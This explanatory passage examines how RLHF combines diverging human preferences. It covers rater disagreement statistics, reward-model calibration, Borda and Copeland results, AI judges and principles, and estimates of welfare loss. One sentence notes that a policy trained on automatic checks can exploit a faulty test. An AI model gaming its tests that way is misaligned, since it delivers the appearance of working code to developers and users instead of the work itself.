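*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5.

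Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted what the raters seemed to disagree about. The table lists the most common causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one.

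| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. If so, the usual assumption that raters share one opinion and differ only by noise is false. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, for example, length is a plausible explanation for a disagreement even if it affected no one's choice.

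Asking the same person twice is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

Suppose people have stable opinions but choose against them 20% of the time. A person who made the same comparison twice would give the same answer 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and two people with identical opinions would agree with each other equally often. If four people with identical opinions rated each pair, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters is therefore compatible with a single shared opinion.

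This calculation is only a rough guide, because the repeat test was small and was about how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Separating error from disagreement requires several raters who each judge the same pairs more than once. If they agree with themselves much more often than with one another, the difference reflects real disagreement.

Some failures the theorems describe have causes other than disagreement about substance. The most common cause in both datasets was response length. By Black's result, raters who differ only in their ideal length don't produce majority cycles. Such cycles are also rare in political elections.

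### Do reward models register the disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs that they agree on. They trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset.

On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and a 66% chance when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's label reduced these figures to 67% and 58%. Skywork, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave 84% and 76%. Some excess over 50% on ties is unavoidable, because any error in the rewards makes one response score higher than the other.

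Pairs on which raters diverged also received large reward differences. One model, trained to predict the raters' combined HelpSteer2 scores directly, put the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. The Bradley–Terry models showed a similar pattern, even those trained on all labels.

Keeping every label is therefore not enough for a reward model to reflect a divided population. The model must also learn from the text which pairs will divide people. The study's own models, which predict a distribution of rewards for each response, did this better. They scored 0.16 higher on a standard measure of how well a score separates diverging pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

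### How many people judge each comparison?

Most theorems about the reward model start from the share of the population that prefers each response. Training data often contain much less information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which only a small subset of comparisons has more than one rater. *ResponseRank* imitates typical RLHF data collection by keeping one randomly chosen label of the four that MultiPref has for each pair.

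Datasets that preserve each rater's label are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Fang and colleagues used four datasets of 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each, with several labels per comparison. But one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models in place of human raters.

Developers may also remove disagreement before training, which makes raters look more decisive than they were. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their study. *ResponseRank* ignored the 26% of individual judgments in MultiPref that were ties, in both training and evaluation.

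A majority vote may not solve the problem if there are few raters. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts on each MultiPref item disagree 50.1% of the time, so the experts' "majority" label depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half of the items.

### When reward fitting respects majorities

Xiao and colleagues, in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that having one label per comparison helps explain why RLHF works well despite its poor theoretical guarantees. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs. They prove that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and that if the recorded choices form a ranking without cycles, the rewards reproduce it.

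This follows from the Borda theorem, whose proof still holds when the win rate $p(a,b)$ is exactly 0 or 1. With a single label, $p(a,b)$ is 1 if the rater chose $a$ and 0 if the rater chose $b$. A response's Borda score is then the share of its comparisons that it won, so the rewards rank responses by their number of wins. If the choices form a ranking of $n$ responses, the best has $n-1$ wins, the next $n-2$, and so on down to zero.

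A majority vote on each pair has the same effect. Suppose there are no ties and let

$$m(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(a,b) > \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } p(a,b) < \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

If the developer fits the rewards to $m$ instead of $p$, with every pair equally frequent, the rewards follow the Copeland rule and rank responses by the number of majority contests they win. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every rater has a complete ranking, the method satisfies four conditions:

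- If every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ gets the higher reward.
- A response that more than half of raters rank first gets the highest reward.
- A response that beats every other by majority gets the highest reward.
- If the majorities form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

If every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats $b$, as well as every response that $b$ beats by majority. So $a$ has more wins, and the unanimity condition holds. With one label per pair, the condition can fail. A single rater might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. All three responses then get the same reward, although the only label comparing A and B favours A.

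Like the Borda theorem, both results assume that the reward model can score each response independently. A reward model that can't do this can reverse even a unanimous preference. Both results also require a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the reward finite for a response that wins every comparison.

### Whose majority is it?

When each pair gets only one label, the "majority" in the theorem is a single person. This matters in the earlier population without a cycle, where 60% of raters rank A≻B≻C, 28% rank B≻C≻A and 12% rank C≻B≻A. A wins both its majority contests, but B has the highest Borda score.

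| Labels for one prompt | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Every rater's choice on every pair | B |
| The whole population's majority on every pair | A |
| One random rater ranks all three | A 60% of the time, B 28%, C 12% |
| A different random rater for each pair | A 36% of the time, B 35%, C 5%, a three-way tie 24% |

In the last two cases, the reward model is always consistent with the recorded choices, but it often fails to identify the response that majorities of the population favour. InstructGPT's procedure resembles the case where one rater ranks all the responses. For a single prompt, a sufficiently flexible reward model would learn that rater's ranking.

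Real reward models also learn from many prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 prompts are so similar that the model gives each of the three kinds of answer a reward that doesn't vary by prompt, and each prompt has one random label per pair of answers. About 60% of the labels then favour A over B, 60% favour A over C, and 88% favour B over C. The fitted model again ranks the answers by the population's Borda scores and puts B first. Single labels therefore produce the result of Xiao and colleagues only if the reward model learns the comparisons for each prompt separately instead of generalising across similar prompts.

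Using the majority vote of a small panel may not prevent this. If three random raters vote on each pair, the majority prefers A to each rival on about 65% of prompts and B to C on 96%. B's average win rate is then 65.6%, slightly higher than A's 64.8%, so B still gets the highest reward. With five raters, A's average rises to 68% and B's is 65%, so A gets the highest reward.

Majority voting also discards the size of each majority. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of users preferred other content, the reward difference was 1.39. Majority voting makes every label favour the other content, so the reward difference grows until a penalty or the end of training stops it. The policy may then almost never mention the grant, even with a $\beta$ of 1. Adopting the Copeland rule to respect majorities therefore makes it harder for the policy to reflect minority preferences.

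Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single labels largely incidental, because it results from the cost of hiring more raters. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair. Majority labels are sensible if the aim is to follow majorities, but they don't recover average utility or preserve the population's preference shares.

### Principles, AI judges and automatic checks

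Developers can get some rewards from programs or AI judges instead of human comparisons. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run tests on code. An AI judge can compare responses using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or score them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

If a program determines the reward, the developer has no raters' preferences to combine, so Arrow's theorem, preference cycles and the Borda result don't apply to that part of training. The policy step stays the same, so the policy can still concentrate on one of several correct methods, as in the earlier evidence on lost diversity, and it can exploit a faulty test. People also have to decide what the test should measure. A program can check whether code runs but not whether its users wanted something simpler.

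AI judges reduce random disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data with language models, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, compared with almost 80% for human raters. Agreement between people and AI judges ranged from about 80% to 90%.

More consistent labels are easier to fit but not necessarily more representative. If 60% of people prefer one response and an AI judge always picks it, the labels look unanimous, as they would after a majority vote. As with human raters, more data won't correct an error that the judges share. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges used to evaluate chatbots consistently named a winner even when people disagreed. The judges gave low marks to chatbots that refused unsafe requests or asked for clarification of unclear ones, although some people would prefer those responses.

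Written principles make the choice between competing aims easier to see. Suppose a rubric scores one response 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, and another 7 and 8. With equal weights, the second wins by 15 to 13. If accuracy counts three times as much, the first wins by 31 to 29. The rubric gives a consistent ranking in both cases, but people who disagree about the weights will disagree about the ranking.

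This disagreement is easier to resolve when there are only two criteria. Suppose each person ranks responses by a weighted sum of the two scores. Then for any two responses, everyone whose weight on accuracy is above some threshold prefers one, and everyone below it prefers the other. With an odd number of people and no ties, the majority always agrees with the person whose weight is in the middle, so majority preferences cannot cycle. With three criteria, cycles can return. If the three groups in the A/B/C population each care about a different criterion, a rubric can score the responses so that each group has the same ranking as before.

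Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution moves the problem from comparing responses to choosing principles. People must agree on the principles, and someone must decide what to do when they conflict. A vote on whole constitutions is a choice among alternatives, so Arrow's theorem can apply. Strategic problems may also become more serious, because a single vote on a principle can affect far more responses than a single comparison can.

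Choosing principles instead of judging individual comparisons still has advantages. People can debate a few principles in public, which they can't do with thousands of separate comparisons. They can also state that a rare but severe harm should outweigh many small benefits, a priority that win rates don't reveal. But an AI judge must then apply the principles to each case, and may do so in ways that the people who approved them would reject.

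Which theorems apply to a particular commercial model depends on how much of its reward came from human comparisons, how many people judged each pair, how the developer handled ties and disagreement, and how strongly the policy was optimised. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Halpern and colleagues provide these details for a current model. Xiao and colleagues rely on OpenAI's accounts of InstructGPT and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023, which can't show how developers divide training among human comparisons, principles and automatic checks in 2026.

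### How much do people lose in practice?

Worst-case theorems don't show how much welfare a method loses with ordinary preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) estimated individual people's preferences in four domains and calculated how several methods would affect each person.

| Domain | Data | Features of each option |
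|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | About 400 choices per person between two patients | 5 |
| Charitable food distribution | 19 participants, 45 choices each | 7 |
| Trolley problems | Choices by people who answered 100 to 500 questions | 20 |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 people with at least 20 choices each | 15 |

They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They measured welfare relative to a coin flip. If a person values response $y$ by $d$ more than $y'$, and the model chooses $y$ with probability $\pi$, the person gains $d(\pi - \tfrac12)$ on that pair. A person's welfare is the average of these gains over all pairs.

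The table applies this measure to the Pell Grant example, with the same utilities as before (1 unit for each of the 80%, 10 for each of the 20%) and raters who never choose by mistake.

| Method | How often the grant information appears | High-income user | Low-income user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise average utility | 100% | −0.5 | +5 | +0.60 |
| Follow a random rater | 20% | +0.3 | −3 | −0.36 |
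| Follow the majority | 0% | +0.5 | −5 | −0.60 |
| Let nobody do worse than a coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF gives each person the same welfare as following a random rater. The proof resembles that of the Borda theorem. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $z$, $\mu_z$ the share of choices for the first response, and $q(z)$ the frequency of the pair. At the minimum of the log loss, the weights $\theta$ satisfy

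$$\sum_z q(z)\,\big[\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle) - \mu_z\big]\,\alpha_z = 0.$$

The model may choose a response more or less often than raters do on particular pairs, but these errors cancel when weighted by the features. Because each person's utility is linear in the same features, the errors also cancel in that person's average welfare. The result requires the same mix of pairs in training and in use, and a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities its rewards predict, as happens at $\beta=1$ with an even reference policy. Strong optimisation would move the model from choosing like a random rater towards always choosing the response with the higher reward.

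On the chatbot data, welfare varied widely between people. RLHF left some people worse off than a coin flip would have, but so did maximising average utility and giving each person an equal chance of deciding. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor protected the people who would have lost most, but it reduced average welfare, and a stricter floor reduced it further. Most of the loss in average welfare came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted strongly with the rest.

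In the trolley problems and the chatbot data, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. In kidney allocation and food distribution, they mostly agreed on that but disagreed about how much the feature mattered.

In theory, giving each person an equal chance of deciding can lose almost all of the achievable welfare if a small group cares strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in their four domains, where the method lost only part of the achievable welfare. They chart the losses but give no percentages in the text.

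The study also bears on strategic raters. If raters never choose by mistake, RLHF in this model is strategyproof, because honest raters already vote for their preferred response every time and can do nothing more to promote it. If honest raters sometimes choose the response they like less, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating. For example, someone who would honestly choose Y 60% of the time can choose it every time, which makes their preference appear much stronger.

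The welfare figures depend on how well the researchers estimated each person's preferences. In the chatbot data, they estimated 15 weights for each person, sometimes from only 20 choices. Random error in those weights could make people look more different than they are, and make the worst-off look worse off. As in the earlier work on average utility, careful raters may also count for too much. The researchers simulated choices between existing responses and did not train a language model, so the results don't include losses from new responses or strong optimisation.
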